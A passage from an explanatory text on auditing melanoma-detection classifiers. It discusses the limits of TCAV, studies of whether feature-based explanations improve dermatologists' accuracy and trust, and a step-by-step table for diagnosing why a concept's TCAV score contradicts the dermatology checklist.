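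The dermatologists did not judge any concept test. DeGrave (2024) explains in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, the dissertation that includes this work, that TCAV could have addressed the same questions but that concerns about its validity ruled it out. One concern was the assumption that a single direction represents each concept well.

An auditor could test this assumption with the blinded design. Dermatologists would see the images that score highest and lowest along a CAV, without being told the criterion, and write down what distinguishes the two groups. Some of the pairs should come from random CAVs, to show how often they find a pattern where there is none.

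### Do concept explanations help doctors?

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested a system that explains each diagnosis with named features and marks them on the image. The system does not use CAVs. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images, and the network learned to detect the features they had marked. It classifies a lesion as melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma features, so the explanation is part of the decision.

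In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and nevi in three phases, and 109 of them contributed to the comparison between the first two.

| Phase | Support | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 66.2% |
| 2 | Diagnosis only | 72.3% |
| 3 | Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% |

The improvement from phase 1 to phase 2 was statistically significant, but the further gain of 0.9 points with explanations was not (p = 0.34). Confidence rose by 12.25% and trust in the system by 17.52% between phases 2 and 3. Since the explanations always came in the last phase, growing familiarity with the task may account for part of these increases.

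When the system was wrong, clinicians also agreed with it more often with explanations (67.9%) than without (63%). The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval for the increase runs from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points, so a harmful effect is possible. An explanation that sounds right to a doctor can increase trust without making the diagnosis more accurate.

Chanda and colleagues also measured how much the system's choice of features overlapped with the clinicians', on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). If each names two features and they share one, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.27 between the system and a clinician, and 0.28 between two clinicians. The system agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases. The annotators knew the correct diagnosis, so the features they marked may partly reflect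 it.

A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a significant benefit. Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and explanations improved their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over AI support without them. That is less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the system, which the researchers interpret as higher mental effort.

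Both studies tested systems built to give explanations in dermatologists' terms. Their results may not apply to explanations derived from CAVs after training, which may describe the classifier inaccurately. Chanda and colleagues noted in 2024 that the work on ExAID had not measured the tool's effect on dermatologists.

### Working through a disagreement

Suppose regression structures get a TCAV score of 0.15 for melanoma, while 95% of the random CAVs score between 0.35 and 0.65. This score indicates a negative effect, but the checklist predicts a positive one. The mismatch may come from the test, the classifier or the checklist.

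| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable layer | Run the test at the same layer on a classifier trained to detect regression | The test misses regression there too |
| Wrong labels | Ask dermatologists to relabel the images without knowing the diagnosis, then refit | The sign changes |
| Confounded images | Match the two sets on diagnosis, lightness and the other criteria | The sign changes |
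| Fault in the classifier | Compare its errors on melanomas with and without regression | It misses more of those with regression |
| Incomplete checklist | Compare the classifier and the checklist on new lesions with a pathologist's diagnosis | The classifier is more accurate on lesions with regression |

The auditor can start by repeating the test at other layers, which needs no new images. If the sign varies between layers, a control classifier trained to detect regression can show which layers are suitable. If the test finds regression in the control at the original layer, that layer is probably not the problem.

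Regression can appear as white or blue areas. Derm7pt labels these separately, so the auditor can fit a CAV to each. If only the CAV for white areas has a negative effect, the classifier responds differently to the two forms, a difference that the combined label obscured.

White areas may also confound the result by making lesions with regression lighter on average. Rahman and colleagues found that making generated images lighter by 10 points on a 100-point scale lowered the melanoma logit by 0.23 to 0.60. The regression CAV could therefore have a negative effect because it partly represents lightness. A positive effect after matching images on lightness would be consistent with the checklist.

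If the effect stays negative, the auditor should check the classifier's diagnoses. Suppose it detects 42 of 60 melanomas with regression (70%) and 54 of 60 otherwise similar melanomas without it (90%). A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, and together with the negative sensitivity it suggests a real fault. Adding or removing regression in generated images would test more directly whether regression causes the classifier to miss melanomas, provided dermatologists confirm that the intended change was made and little else changed.

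If the classifier misses no more melanomas with regression than without it, the auditor can compare the classifier with the checklist on new lesions. The auditor has to score both against the pathologist's diagnosis, because scoring the classifier against the checklist would mark it wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with the checklist.

Criteria with the expected sign need the same checks as those with an unexpected one. An auditor who changes the layer, labels or images only when the sign is unexpected, and stops once it looks right, will overstate how well the classifier agrees with dermatologists' expectations.
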